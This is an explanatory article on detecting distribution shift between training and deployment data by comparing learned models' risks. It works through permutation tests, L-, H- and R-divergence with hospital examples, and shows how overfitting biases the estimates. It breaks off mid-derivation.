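# Detecting distribution shift by comparing the risks of learned models, and how overfitting distorts the estimate

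## Training data, deployment data and what a test for shift decides

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and the distribution of the data it is used on after deployment. Supervised learning theory usually assumes that the two distributions are the same, and a model's measured accuracy carries over to new data only as far as that assumption holds. Statisticians and computer scientists have therefore developed tests that compare a sample of training data with a sample of deployment data. One family of tests fits one or more models to the samples and compares their average losses, known as risks. Overfitting can distort this comparison, because a model can score well on a small sample simply by fitting that sample's random variation.

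### A classifier moved to another hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it, was 0.802 on new films from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The two patient populations differed widely in mean age (63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH) and in the share of films labelled as pneumonia (34.2% and 1.2%). Newer models have the same problem. *NeuroPlast* (2026), a paper on medical image classifiers, reported a skin cancer model whose accuracy fell from 81.7% on images from Vienna to 65.2% on images from Barcelona.

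Let p stand for the distribution behind the training data, here the films and diagnoses of Mount Sinai, and q for the distribution behind the deployment data, here those of the NIH. A loss is a number that scores one prediction against the truth. If a model gives a film an 80% chance of pneumonia and the patient has it, the squared-error loss is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04; if the patient is healthy, it is 0.8² = 0.64. Risk is the average loss, and it comes in two forms, which Zhao and Cao (2023), in *R-divergence for Estimating Model-oriented Distribution Discrepancy*, define in the standard way. For a model h, inputs x, labels y and a loss function ℓ, the expected risk on p and the empirical risk on a sample of N examples from p are

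$$\epsilon_p(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,\ell(h(x),y),\qquad \hat\epsilon_{\hat p}(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

Nobody can compute the expected risk, because nobody holds the whole distribution. The empirical risk is an estimate of it.

How well the empirical risk estimates the expected risk depends on how h was chosen. A learning procedure chooses from a hypothesis class, the set of models it can produce, such as every setting of the weights in a given network. The fitted model is the one in the class with the lowest empirical risk on the training sample, though practical training only approximates it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains why this choice makes the training sample unreliable for estimating the expected risk. If someone fixes the model before drawing the data, the empirical risk is an average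 of independent quantities and settles near the expected risk as N grows. But training uses the data to choose the model, so the empirical risk is measured on the same examples that determined the choice.

Suppose 1,024 models each label films "pneumonia" or "healthy" by coin flip, and ten films are used to choose among them. On average, one model gets all ten right, so its empirical error is zero although its expected error is 50%. Zhao's bound for finite hypothesis classes quantifies the effect. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the empirical error rate of a model chosen in advance lies within 4.3 percentage points of its expected rate, but for a model picked from a million the margin widens to 9.4 points. For large networks, worst-case bounds based on parameter counts are typically too loose to be useful.

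This fitting of accidents is called overfitting, and it makes the loss on the training sample lower than the loss on fresh data. In the extreme case, called interpolation, the model has zero loss on every training example. The usual remedy is to measure the loss on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that were not used in fitting. Zech and colleagues assigned 70% of patients to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to the final test. They split by patient rather than by film so that no one's X-rays appeared in more than one set. The figure of 0.802 comes from held-out patients, so overfitting to individual training films cannot account for the drop to 0.717.

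### Three kinds of shift

Each example has an input X and a label Y, and a shift can affect different parts of their joint distribution. Zhao classifies the common cases by which parts change and which stay the same.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs, P(X) | the label given the input, P(Y\|X) | a different scanner |
| Label shift | the class frequencies, P(Y) | the input given the label, P(X\|Y) | pneumonia is rarer but looks the same |
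| Concept shift | the label given the input, P(Y\|X) | nothing in particular | new criteria for the diagnosis |

Real transfers mix these kinds of shift. Mount Sinai and the NIH differed in their patients, the frequency of pneumonia and the method of labelling. The NIH labels came from software that applied handwritten rules to the radiologists' reports, and the Mount Sinai labels came from a statistical model that Zech and colleagues had trained on 405 hand-labelled reports. The same film might well have received different labels in the two places, which would be concept shift.

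The categories also overlap more than the table suggests. If a film's features are ten times as common among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it, Bayes' rule gives an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where the disease's frequency is 34.2%, and an 11% chance at the NIH, where it is 1.2%. The difference in frequency changes the right prediction for the film even though the disease looks the same in both hospitals.

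Without deployment labels, a monitor has only the inputs, so it can detect a shift only if P(X) changes. Covariate shift changes P(X) by definition. Concept shift may not. If doctors change their criteria but the patients stay the same, the films stay the same too. Label shift can change P(X), because when sick and healthy patients produce different films, a change in their proportions changes the pool of films. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) are therefore too strict when they write, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, that covariate shift is the only kind anyone can identify without labels.

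Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, use that trace to tell label shift from covariate shift. They estimate the new class frequencies from the classifier's outputs, resample the labelled reference images to match, and compare the two sets of images again. If the difference disappears, they attribute it to the class frequencies, and if it persists, they conclude that the images themselves have changed. The procedure works only if each class still looks as it did before, which cannot be fully checked with unlabelled data. Zhao points out more generally that no method is safe against arbitrary shift, because two deployment settings can fit the same training data and still require opposite predictions on inputs that the data never covered.

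### False alarms and power

The empirical risks of two finite samples are almost never equal, even when p and q are the same. A two-sample test of the null hypothesis p = q checks whether the samples differ by more than chance would readily produce. It computes a statistic from the two samples, such as the gap between their mean losses, and rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic passes a threshold.

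The test can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm (a Type I error) is a rejection when p = q, and the tester chooses a ceiling α for its probability, commonly 5%. A miss (a Type II error) is a failure to reject when p and q differ. Test power is the probability of avoiding a miss, and it depends on how far apart the distributions are and on the sample sizes. Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax optimality of permutation tests*, therefore state the alternative hypothesis as p and q being at least a distance ε apart, and ask how large ε must be for a test to detect the difference reliably.

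A test that detects no shift does not show that the distributions are the same. Zech and colleagues also tried the Mount Sinai model on films from a hospital network in Indiana, where the AUC was 0.756. The drop from 0.802 was not statistically significant (P = 0.273). But only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana films showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval, 0.674 to 0.838, included both no drop and a larger drop than the one at the NIH.

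### A permutation test on eight losses

A permutation test obtains its threshold from the data. Suppose a hospital has a trained model and computes its loss on four held-out patients at the old site and four patients at the new one:

- old site: 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 (mean 0.30)
- new site: 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 (mean 0.70)

The test then runs as follows.

1. Choose a statistic before looking at the data. Here it is the mean loss at the new site minus the mean loss at the old site, which comes to 0.40.
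2. Pool the eight losses and drop the site names.
3. Go through every way of handing four of the eight losses to the "new" site. There are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70. Compute the gap for each.
4. Count the splits whose gap is at least as large as the real one, including the real one. There are two: the actual split, and the split that gives the new site 0.55 in place of 0.40, for a gap of 0.475.
5. Divide by the number of splits. The p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, and since this is below 0.05 the test raises an alarm.

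With four patients in each group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014, which occurs when every new loss is above every old one. A test at the 1% level therefore cannot detect a shift at the new hospital, however large it is.

That figure is for a one-sided test, which looks only for higher losses at the new site. If the statistic is the absolute gap, swapping the two groups in a split gives the same value. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, note that two-sided tests on groups of equal size have fewer distinct outcomes for this reason. The smallest possible p-value becomes 1/35. The eight losses above give 4/70, or 0.057, so the two-sided test does not raise the alarm that the one-sided test did.

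The procedure is valid because the observations are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the old and new patients come from the same distribution, then given the eight values, each of the 70 splits was equally likely to be the real one. At α = 5%, the test rejects on at most three of the 70 splits, because 4/70 exceeds 5%. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 3/70, or 4.3%, for any eight values, and so also overall. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) proves the general result without using any property of the statistic. The guarantee would hold even if the statistic were the gap between the fourth decimal digits of the losses instead of the mean gap. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds the only condition on the choice of statistic, which is that the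 tester must make it before seeing the data.

The decimal-digit test would also be useless, since it would raise an alarm hardly more often after a real shift than without one. *DOMIC* (2026), a paper on detecting change points, shows that the limit applies to every valid test of exchangeability. A test that keeps its false alarm rate at α can reject on at most a share α of the reorderings of any data set. With eight losses, it can raise an alarm on at most three of the 70 splits. The choice of statistic determines which three, and the test has power only if real shifts tend to produce those splits.

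Larger samples have too many splits to list. For example, 400 points can be divided into two groups of 200 in about 10¹¹⁹ ways, so testers draw random shuffles instead. If b of m shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), which counts the real split among the shuffles. Phipson and Smyth found that much published software used b/m, which can be zero and raises too many false alarms. At a nominal 5% level, the false alarm rate with b/m is 2/21, or 9.5%, for 20 shuffles and 5.9% for 100.

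Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, ran the corrected test on two public chest X-ray classifiers, comparing 200 images with 200 others and using 999 shuffles. They tested a summary of each network's internal features and, separately, its raw outputs for five diagnoses. On unshifted images, each test raised one or two false alarms in 30 trials, about what a 5% level should give. They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness, blur or rotation. The test on internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. Which test does better depends on the shift. Roschewitz and colleagues found that tests on outputs were better at detecting changes in disease frequency, but on chest X-rays they caught under 5% of changes in the proportion of women, no more than the false alarms expected at the usual level.

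Exchangeability can fail even when p = q. If the old site's losses come from patients in the training set, overfitting has lowered them, so shuffling them with the new site's losses is no longer valid. Repeated measurements can also break exchangeability. Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole exams in a dataset with four mammograms per exam, because shuffling single images would have inflated the false alarm rate.

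The result of a two-sample test also applies to the sample as a whole. Deciding whether one particular film comes from outside the training distribution is a separate problem, called out-of-distribution detection.

### Which labels are available

The eight-loss example assumed that someone knew the right diagnosis for all eight patients. With labels for both samples, a tester can compute any model's loss on either sample and compare the risks directly. Retrospective studies such as the one by Zech and colleagues have such labels.

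A working deployment more often has labels for the training data only. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts death within two weeks for patients in seven Toronto hospitals. They tested for shift in the model's outputs because they judged it impractical to wait for performance to fall visibly, since true outcomes are hard to obtain in time. When only the training data has labels, a method can measure the risk on p but must either estimate the risk on q, as Importance Divergence does by reweighting labelled training examples, or find a substitute for it.

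When neither sample has labels, risk can still be defined if the model's task is to reproduce or describe the input itself. Zhao and Cao write the loss so that the target can be a label or the input x. If the target is x and the model is a network that compresses and reconstructs images, the loss can be computed on every image from either hospital. That loss measures how well the network reproduces the images, which may have little to do with how well a classifier diagnoses from them.

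## Four ways to turn risk into a measure of difference

The permutation test on eight patients used the gap between two mean losses as its statistic. With unlimited data from both hospitals, that gap would converge to the difference between one model's expected risks on p and q. Statistics that use other models converge to other values, some of which are zero even when p and q differ. The measures are easiest to compare on whole distributions, where nothing has to be estimated and so there is no overfitting.

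### The risk gap and L-divergence

Let $h_p$ be the model in the hypothesis class $\mathcal H$ with the lowest expected risk on p. The plainest measure is the change in this model's risk when it moves from p to q:

$$G(p,q)=\epsilon_q(h_p)-\epsilon_p(h_p).$$

This number matters most directly to a hospital with a trained model. It depends on which distribution came first, and it is negative if the deployment data are easier to predict than the training data.

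The risk gap describes only one model. L-divergence is the largest gap over the whole class:

$$D_L(p,q)=\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\,\lvert\epsilon_p(h)-\epsilon_q(h)\rvert.$$

It follows that $\epsilon_q(h)\le\epsilon_p(h)+D_L(p,q)$ for every model in the class, including models not yet trained. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, used $D_L$ to derive error bounds for slowly changing data. They point out that the class always contains a model whose risks under $p$ and $q$ differ by an amount as close to $D_L(p,q)$ as one likes.

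L-divergence grew out of research on domain adaptation, in which a model learns from one kind of labelled data and is used on another kind of data. An older measure, the L1 distance, adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities that p and q give to each outcome. It also limits how much any model's risk can change. But Mohri and Muñoz Medina object that it can be large even when learning would go well, that it does not depend on the loss or the hypothesis class, and that nobody can estimate it accurately and efficiently from finite samples.

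Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, trace the alternative to a 1996 definition by Devroye and co-authors, which compares p and q only on a chosen set of regions. Kifer and co-authors took it up in 2004, and Ben-David and co-authors applied it to domain adaptation in 2007. Mansour and colleagues then extended the idea from classification errors to arbitrary losses. Their discrepancy is

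$$\mathrm{disc}(p,q)=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\bigl\lvert\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\,\ell(h'(x),h(x))-\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\,\ell(h'(x),h(x))\bigr\rvert.$$

This measure scores one model against the other's predictions, so it needs no true labels. Mohri and Muñoz Medina replaced those predictions with true labels, which gave the formula for $D_L$. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, used that version to decide how much to trust data from different sources. Zhao and Cao cite their definition and call it L-divergence.

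### Generalised entropy and H-divergence

H-divergence starts from the lowest risk that any model in the class can achieve on a distribution:

$$H(p)=\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\epsilon_p(h).$$

DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, proposed that in a decision problem with specified actions and losses, the loss function should determine how to measure uncertainty. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, use the term generalised entropy for H(p), the lowest expected loss any model can achieve when the data follow the distribution p. If the model is a single constant and the loss is squared error, the best constant is the mean and the entropy is the variance.

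Generalised entropy is concave, which means that the entropy of a mixture is at least the average of the separate entropies. Let u = (p + q)/2 be the equal mixture. The proof takes one line:

$$H(u)=\inf_h\tfrac12\bigl[\epsilon_p(h)+\epsilon_q(h)\bigr]\;\ge\;\tfrac12\inf_h\epsilon_p(h)+\tfrac12\inf_h\epsilon_q(h)=\tfrac12H(p)+\tfrac12H(q).$$

The first equality holds because a model's risk on the mixture is the average of its risks on p and q. The inequality holds because choosing a model separately for each distribution can never give a higher average risk than choosing one model for both. The same argument works for unequal mixtures.

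Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making*, used this inequality to define H-divergence. (Shengjia Zhao, the first author, is not the Zhilin Zhao of the R-divergence paper.) Two versions are

$$D_{\text{Jensen}}=H(u)-\tfrac12\bigl(H(p)+H(q)\bigr),\qquad D_{\min}=H(u)-\min\bigl(H(p),H(q)\bigr).$$

For the Jensen form, the paper offers a picture in terms of storage. Suppose p and q describe where two stocks of goods lie, a model is the site of a depot, and the loss is the cost of carrying one unit there. Then the Jensen form is half of what a company saves by building one depot for each stock instead of one for both. The min form adds another quantity to this. Since the smaller of two numbers is their average minus half their difference,

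$$D_{\min}=D_{\text{Jensen}}+\tfrac12\lvert H(p)-H(q)\rvert.$$

The min form therefore also rises when one distribution is harder to predict than the other, even if separate models would save nothing.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is one of two well-known special cases of the Jensen form. Here the model may be any probability distribution a, and the loss is −log a(x). As Grünwald and Dawid note, the best choice of a is p itself, so H(p) is the Shannon entropy. The Jensen form is then the Jensen-Shannon divergence by definition. For example, a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails each have zero entropy. Their mixture has an entropy of one bit, so the divergence is one bit, its maximum.

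The other special case is squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a common statistic for two-sample tests. It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two points are. The kernel represents each point x as a vector k(x, ·), often with infinitely many dimensions, and squared MMD is the squared distance between the mean vectors of p and q. Zhao and colleagues obtain it as follows:

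1. Let the model be any vector a in this space, with the loss 4‖k(x, ·) − a‖².
2. The best a for a distribution is its mean vector, so the entropy is four times the variance around that mean.
3. The variance of the mixture is the average of the two variances plus a quarter of the squared distance between the means.
4. Subtracting the average entropy leaves four times that quarter, which is the squared distance itself.

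Domain adaptation uses a different measure with almost the same name, the $\mathcal H$-divergence, from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). The script $\mathcal H$ stands for the hypothesis class, while the H in H-divergence stands for entropy. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) explains that the $\mathcal H$-divergence depends on how well classifiers in the class can tell examples of p from examples of q. Up to a constant factor, it is the largest difference that any classifier in the class can produce between the share of p and the share of q it labels positive. Its definition involves neither a loss nor a lowest achievable risk.

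### R-divergence and the upper limit on all four

R-divergence uses the model $h_u$ that has the lowest expected risk on the mixture. Zhao and Cao define it as the gap between that model's risks on the two parts:

$$D_R(p,q)=\lvert\epsilon_p(h_u)-\epsilon_q(h_u)\rvert.$$

L-divergence is never smaller than R-divergence, because L-divergence is the largest risk gap of any model in the class, and R-divergence is the risk gap of one such model, $h_u$. For the same reason, L-divergence is never smaller than the risk gap of $h_p$.

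L-divergence also limits both forms of H-divergence, to half its own value. Suppose p is the easier distribution, so that H(p) ≤ H(q). The best model for p need not be the best for the mixture, so

$$H(u)\le\tfrac12\epsilon_p(h_p)+\tfrac12\epsilon_q(h_p)\le H(p)+\tfrac12D_L(p,q).$$

Subtracting H(p) from both ends gives $D_{\min}\le\tfrac12D_L$, and the Jensen form is never larger than the min form. If L-divergence is zero, so are all the other measures.

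### Three cases with a one-number model

Suppose a hospital predicts a laboratory value, and its model can only give the same constant a for every patient. With squared error as the loss, the risk of a on a distribution with mean μ and variance σ² is σ² + (μ − a)². Every measure can then be worked out by hand in three cases:

- **Case A.** The average moves. The old values follow N(−1, 1), a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and the new ones follow N(1, 1).
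- **Case B.** The spread grows. Both means are 0, but the variance rises from 1 to 4.
- **Case C.** The shape changes. The old values follow N(0, 1), and the new laboratory reports only −1 or +1, each half of the time.

| Measure | Formula for this model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-divergence, Jensen form | $\tfrac14(\mu_p-\mu_q)^2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H-divergence, min form | $\tfrac14(\mu_p-\mu_q)^2+\tfrac12\lvert\sigma_p^2-\sigma_q^2\rvert$ | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
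| R-divergence | $\lvert\sigma_p^2-\sigma_q^2\rvert$ | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Risk gap of the model fitted on p | $(\mu_p-\mu_q)^2+\sigma_q^2-\sigma_p^2$ | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| L-divergence, constants from −2 to 2 | largest gap over the constants | 8 | 3 | 0 |

In case A, the best constant for the old values is −1. Its risk is 1 at the old site and 1 + 2² = 5 at the new one, a gap of 4. The best constant for the mixture is 0, which is one unit from each mean and has a risk of 2 at both sites, so R-divergence is zero. R-divergence would still be zero if the means were −100 and 100, although the risk at each site would then be 10,001. Case A is therefore a counterexample to Zhao and Cao's claim that the best model for the mixture performs differently on p and q whenever the two differ.

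A richer model does not fix this. If the model can be any probability density a, with loss −log a(x), the best density for the mixture in case A is the mixture itself. The mixture is symmetric around 0, so its expected loss is the same under both distributions, and R-divergence is again zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which uses the same models and loss, is about 0.49 bits.

L-divergence has the opposite problem in case A. The gap for a constant a is 4|a|, so the result depends on how extreme the permitted constants are. It is 8 for constants between −2 and 2, and 40 for constants between −10 and 10. The 40 comes from predicting 10 or −10 for everyone. Nobody would use the constant 10 at either site, because its risks are 122 and 82. Zhao and Cao make the general criticism that models unrelated to either distribution can bias the measure.

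In case B, the constant 0 is best at both sites, and a separate model for the new site would save nothing. This makes the Jensen form zero. But the new values are harder to predict, and the risk of every constant rises by 3. Splitting the risk gap into two parts separates this case from case A:

$$G(p,q)=\bigl[\epsilon_q(h_p)-H(q)\bigr]+\bigl[H(q)-H(p)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the extra risk on q from keeping the old model when a better one exists, and the second is the change in how hard the data are to predict. The gap is 4 + 0 in case A and 0 + 3 in case B.

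Every measure in the table is zero in case C, because the risk of a constant under squared error depends only on the mean and variance, which are the same for both distributions. Yet their Jensen-Shannon divergence is one bit, the largest possible value. Zhao and colleagues point out that the divergence is always one bit between a normal distribution and a distribution on a countable set of points, since the normal distribution gives those points zero probability.

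The zero in case C comes from the choice of model and loss, not from H-divergence itself. Squared MMD is also a Jensen form, and with the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2) it equals 0.56 in case A, 0.09 in case B and 0.04 in case C.

### An error in the theory of H-divergence

Case B contradicts Proposition 3 of Zhao and colleagues' paper, which states that H-divergence is positive if and only if p and q have no best model in common. The proposition is meant to cover every version of the measure. In case B, p and q share their only best model, the constant 0, so the min form should be zero, but it is 1.5.

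The mistake is in the second half of the proof. The paper's general definition applies a function φ to two gaps, θ = H(u) − H(p) and λ = H(u) − H(q). It requires φ to be continuous, positive whenever θ + λ is positive, and zero at (0, 0). The Jensen form takes the average of the two gaps, and the min form takes the larger one. If p and q share a best model, that model is also best for the mixture, and the proof correctly derives θ + λ = 0. It then wrongly concludes that φ must be zero, which the definition guarantees only when both gaps are zero. In case B the gaps are 1.5 and −1.5, so the Jensen form gives zero but the min form gives 1.5.

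The proposition is correct for the Jensen form but not for the min form. The min divergence is zero exactly when p and q share a best model and that model has the same risk on both, because $D_{\min}=D_{\text{Jensen}}+\tfrac12\lvert H(p)-H(q)\rvert$.

The error affects how to interpret the measure. Zhao and colleagues say that the H-divergence is zero if the same generative model (a model of how the data arise) fits both distributions best. But if the models are normal distributions with variance 1 and an adjustable mean, and the loss is −log a(x), then N(0, 1) is the best fit to both sites in case B, and the min form is 0.75 rather than zero.

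The error does no harm in the paper's own example of feature selection, which also uses the min form. The authors look for the personal details that best predict income by comparing the real joint distribution of each detail and income with one in which the two are independent. Under independence, the best logistic regression does not use the detail, so its loss depends only on how common each income group is, which is the same in both distributions. If this regression is also the best one for the real data, its risk is the same on both, and the min form is zero, as the proposition requires.

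### Ties between models

Zhao and Cao define $h_u$ only as one of the models with the lowest risk on the mixture. If several models tie, R-divergence can depend on which one the analyst picks, a further problem that the three cases do not show.

For example, suppose a model must choose one of three diagnoses and give it to every patient. The loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one.

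| Diagnosis | Share at the old site | Share at the new site | Risk on the mixture | Gap between the sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 40% | 40% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bronchitis | 60% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Asthma | 0% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

"Pneumonia" and "bronchitis" are equally good on the mixture, so R-divergence is either 0 or 0.4, depending on which one is chosen. A tiny change in the frequencies would break the tie, and the value would jump. H-divergence is not ambiguous, because it uses the lowest risk regardless of which model achieves it. Here its Jensen form is 0.1 and its min form is 0.2. The risk gap of a model fitted on p is also ambiguous if several models tie on p.

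Grünwald and Dawid describe a condition, relative strictness, that would remove the ambiguity. It requires that models that tie for the lowest risk on one distribution in a family also have equal risks on every other distribution in it. If the condition holds for a family that contains p, q and their mixture, R-divergence has a single value. Squared error with a constant prediction meets the condition because each distribution has only one best constant.

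### Is a blind spot a defect?

Several of these authors consider it an advantage that a measure can be zero for different distributions. Konstantinov and Lampert call most standard distances "overly strict" because they do not depend on the learning problem. Zhao and Cao call a discrepancy "model-oriented" if it does depend on the problem, through the hypothesis class and the loss. On this view, two datasets can count as the same for one model and different for another. In an example from *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence, a relative of Ben-David and colleagues' measure, takes very different values for the same two datasets under two classes of classifier.

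Zhao and colleagues motivate H-divergence with the example of choosing a crop. They compare the weather of 1981–1999 with that of 2000–2019. An action is the choice of one crop for a whole period, and the loss reflects the crop's yield and market price. H-divergence then measures how much a region loses by growing the same crop in both periods instead of switching. A measure for people making this choice can reasonably ignore a change in the weather that leaves the best crop the same.

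They also argue that blind spots matter little in a two-sample test, because no test can guarantee its power against every possible difference with finite data. They are right about guarantees, but blind spots matter more than this argument suggests. In case C, a test based on MMD with the kernel above becomes more likely to detect the change as the samples grow, while a comparison of the expected risks of constants under squared error would find no difference however much data there was.

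The argument from decisions is sound as long as the measure matches the decision. In case B, someone deciding whether to fit a new model gets the right answer from the Jensen form, since a new model would be no better. But someone who has promised a certain accuracy gets the wrong answer, because the squared error has risen from 1 to 4. Likewise, in the crop example, harvests could fall everywhere while the best crop stayed the same, and the Jensen form would be zero.

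The argument is weaker for R-divergence in case A. Zhao and Cao motivate their measure with the danger that the model that performs best on the training data may fail when the test data follow another distribution. This happens in case A, where the old model has a risk of 5 at a site where 1 is achievable, yet R-divergence is zero. R-divergence only measures whether a model fitted to both sites together would be equally accurate at each.

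## How overfitting hides a shift or invents one

H-divergence and its relatives have exact values on whole distributions. A hospital has only samples, so it must use empirical risks in place of expected risks and fitted models in place of the best possible ones. Zhao and Cao argue that this substitution harms H-divergence in particular, because an analyst estimates it by fitting a model to a sample and then using the model's loss on that same sample. A flexible network can reach a low loss on almost any small sample. The losses on the old data, the new data and the mixture then all come out low, the differences between them shrink, and two very different distributions can look alike. Zhao and Cao propose R-divergence to fix this.

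The criticism that overfitting can hide a real shift is correct about H-divergence. Other comparisons of risk instead show a shift where there is none. A biased estimate can still provide a good test for shift.

### The estimator and its guarantee

Zhao and colleagues start with m examples from each distribution. They pair the examples from p with the examples from q, and for each pair they flip a coin to decide which of the two to keep. This gives a third sample, also of m examples, from the mixture u. They then fit one model to each of the three samples. If Ĥ is the lowest empirical risk that any model in the class achieves on a sample, the two forms of the estimate are

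$$\hat D_{\text{Jensen}}=\hat H(\hat u)-\tfrac12\bigl(\hat H(\hat p)+\hat H(\hat q)\bigr),\qquad \hat D_{\min}=\hat H(\hat u)-\min\bigl(\hat H(\hat p),\hat H(\hat q)\bigr).$$

Their convergence theorem covers losses between 0 and some limit C. If p = q, then for any t > 0

$$\Pr\bigl[\hat D\ge t\bigr]\le 4\exp\Bigl(-\frac{t^2m}{2C^2}\Bigr),$$

and for any p and q

$$\Pr\bigl[\,\lvert\hat D-D\rvert\ge 4R+t\,\bigr]\le 4\exp\Bigl(-\frac{t^2m}{2C^2}\Bigr).$$

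R is the larger of the class's Rademacher complexities for p and q. Rademacher complexity measures how easily the class fits random noise.

The proof of the first bound shows why overfitting does no damage when there is no shift:

1. Replacing one example in a sample changes the lowest empirical risk by at most C/m.
2. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of many independent variables, the lowest empirical risk therefore stays close to its own average.
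3. If p = q, all three samples follow the same distribution, so their lowest empirical risks have the same average. Overfitting may have pulled that average far below H(p), but it has done so equally for all three.
4. The subtraction cancels the common average and leaves only random variation.

With C = 1 and 1,000 examples per sample, the probability of an estimate of 0.1 or more is at most 2.7%, however large the network. But an estimator that always returned zero would also satisfy this bound. For finding a shift, the second bound is the one that matters, and it depends on R. R is the expected value of the largest signed average of losses that any model in the class can reach when each example is given a random sign, +1 or −1. If the class is flexible enough to produce any pattern of losses, some model has loss C on the examples with a plus and 0 on the rest, so R equals C/2. The margin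 4R is then 2C, which allows any possible error because neither form of H-divergence can exceed C/2.

The second bound is useful for simpler classes. If the class is finite, or has a fixed number of bounded parameters on which the loss depends smoothly, R shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, and the estimate converges to the true divergence.

For the richest classes, no estimator could do better. A finite version of an argument by Zhao and colleagues shows this for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose model class contains every probability distribution. Let p be a normal distribution, draw ten million numbers from it, and let q be the uniform distribution over those numbers. The divergence between p and q is one bit, the maximum. But 100 draws from q contain a repeated number only about once in 2,000 attempts, and without a repeat they look exactly like 100 draws from p. With samples of this size,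 any estimator must therefore give nearly the same answers whether the divergence is zero or one bit. The theorem does not cover this case because the loss −log a(x) has no upper limit.

### Shrinkage in a model with k cells

The theorem limits the error without giving its size or direction. A small model that can be solved exactly gives both. Suppose a hospital predicts a laboratory value from a patient's age band, sex and ward. These details sort the patients into k cells, and the model predicts one number for each cell, with squared error as the loss. Assume that

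- each site supplies m patients, spread evenly, so that every cell has n = m/k patients from each site;
- the values within a cell vary around the cell's mean with variance s² at both sites;
- each cell's mean at the new site differs from its mean at the old site by d.

Within a cell, the model predicts a single constant and is scored by squared error, as in the three earlier cases. The lowest risks are therefore H(p) = H(q) = s² and H(u) = s² + d²/4, so the true Jensen form is d²/4.

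The fitted model does not know the true mean μ of a cell. It predicts the average ȳ of the n patients in its sample, and that average is closer to those patients than μ is:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar y)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\mu)^2-n(\bar y-\mu)^2.$$

The two terms on the right have expected values ns² and s². Dividing by n gives an expected loss of s²(1 − 1/n), which is s²(1 − k/m). If the analyst pairs patients from the same cell, the mixture sample also has n patients per cell, now with variance s² + d²/4, and the same calculation gives (s² + d²/4)(1 − k/m). The expected estimate is the difference:

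$$\mathbb E\,\hat D_{\text{Jensen}}=\Bigl(s^2+\frac{d^2}{4}\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\frac km\Bigr)-s^2\Bigl(1-\frac km\Bigr)=\frac{d^2}{4}\Bigl(1-\frac km\Bigr).$$

The noise variance cancels, and the shrinkage depends only on k/m, the number of fitted values per patient. With m = 100, s² = 4 and d = 2, the true divergence is 1, and the expected values are as follows.

| Cells | Patients per cell and site | Loss on one site's sample | Loss on the mixture sample | Estimate |
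|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 cells, the model interpolates. It reproduces every patient's value exactly, so all three losses are zero and the estimate does not show the shift. Zhao and Cao describe this fault. It comes from small samples rather than from the measure itself, because with 10 cells and 1,000 patients from each site, the expected estimate is 0.99.

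### Why the mixture sample has only m examples

The analyst has 2m examples but uses coin flips to choose only m of them for fitting the mixture model. Zhao and colleagues consider using all 2m and reject the idea, because a model fitted to twice as much data overfits less. The loss on the mixture would then no longer be too low by the same amount as the other two losses.

In the cell model, the best single prediction for a cell's 2n patients is the midpoint between the two sites' averages. Compared with separate predictions, this raises the loss by a quarter of the squared distance between the averages. Each average has its own sampling error, with variance s²/n, so the expected squared distance is d² + 2s²/n. The expected estimate becomes

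$$\frac{d^2}{4}+\frac{s^2k}{2m}.$$

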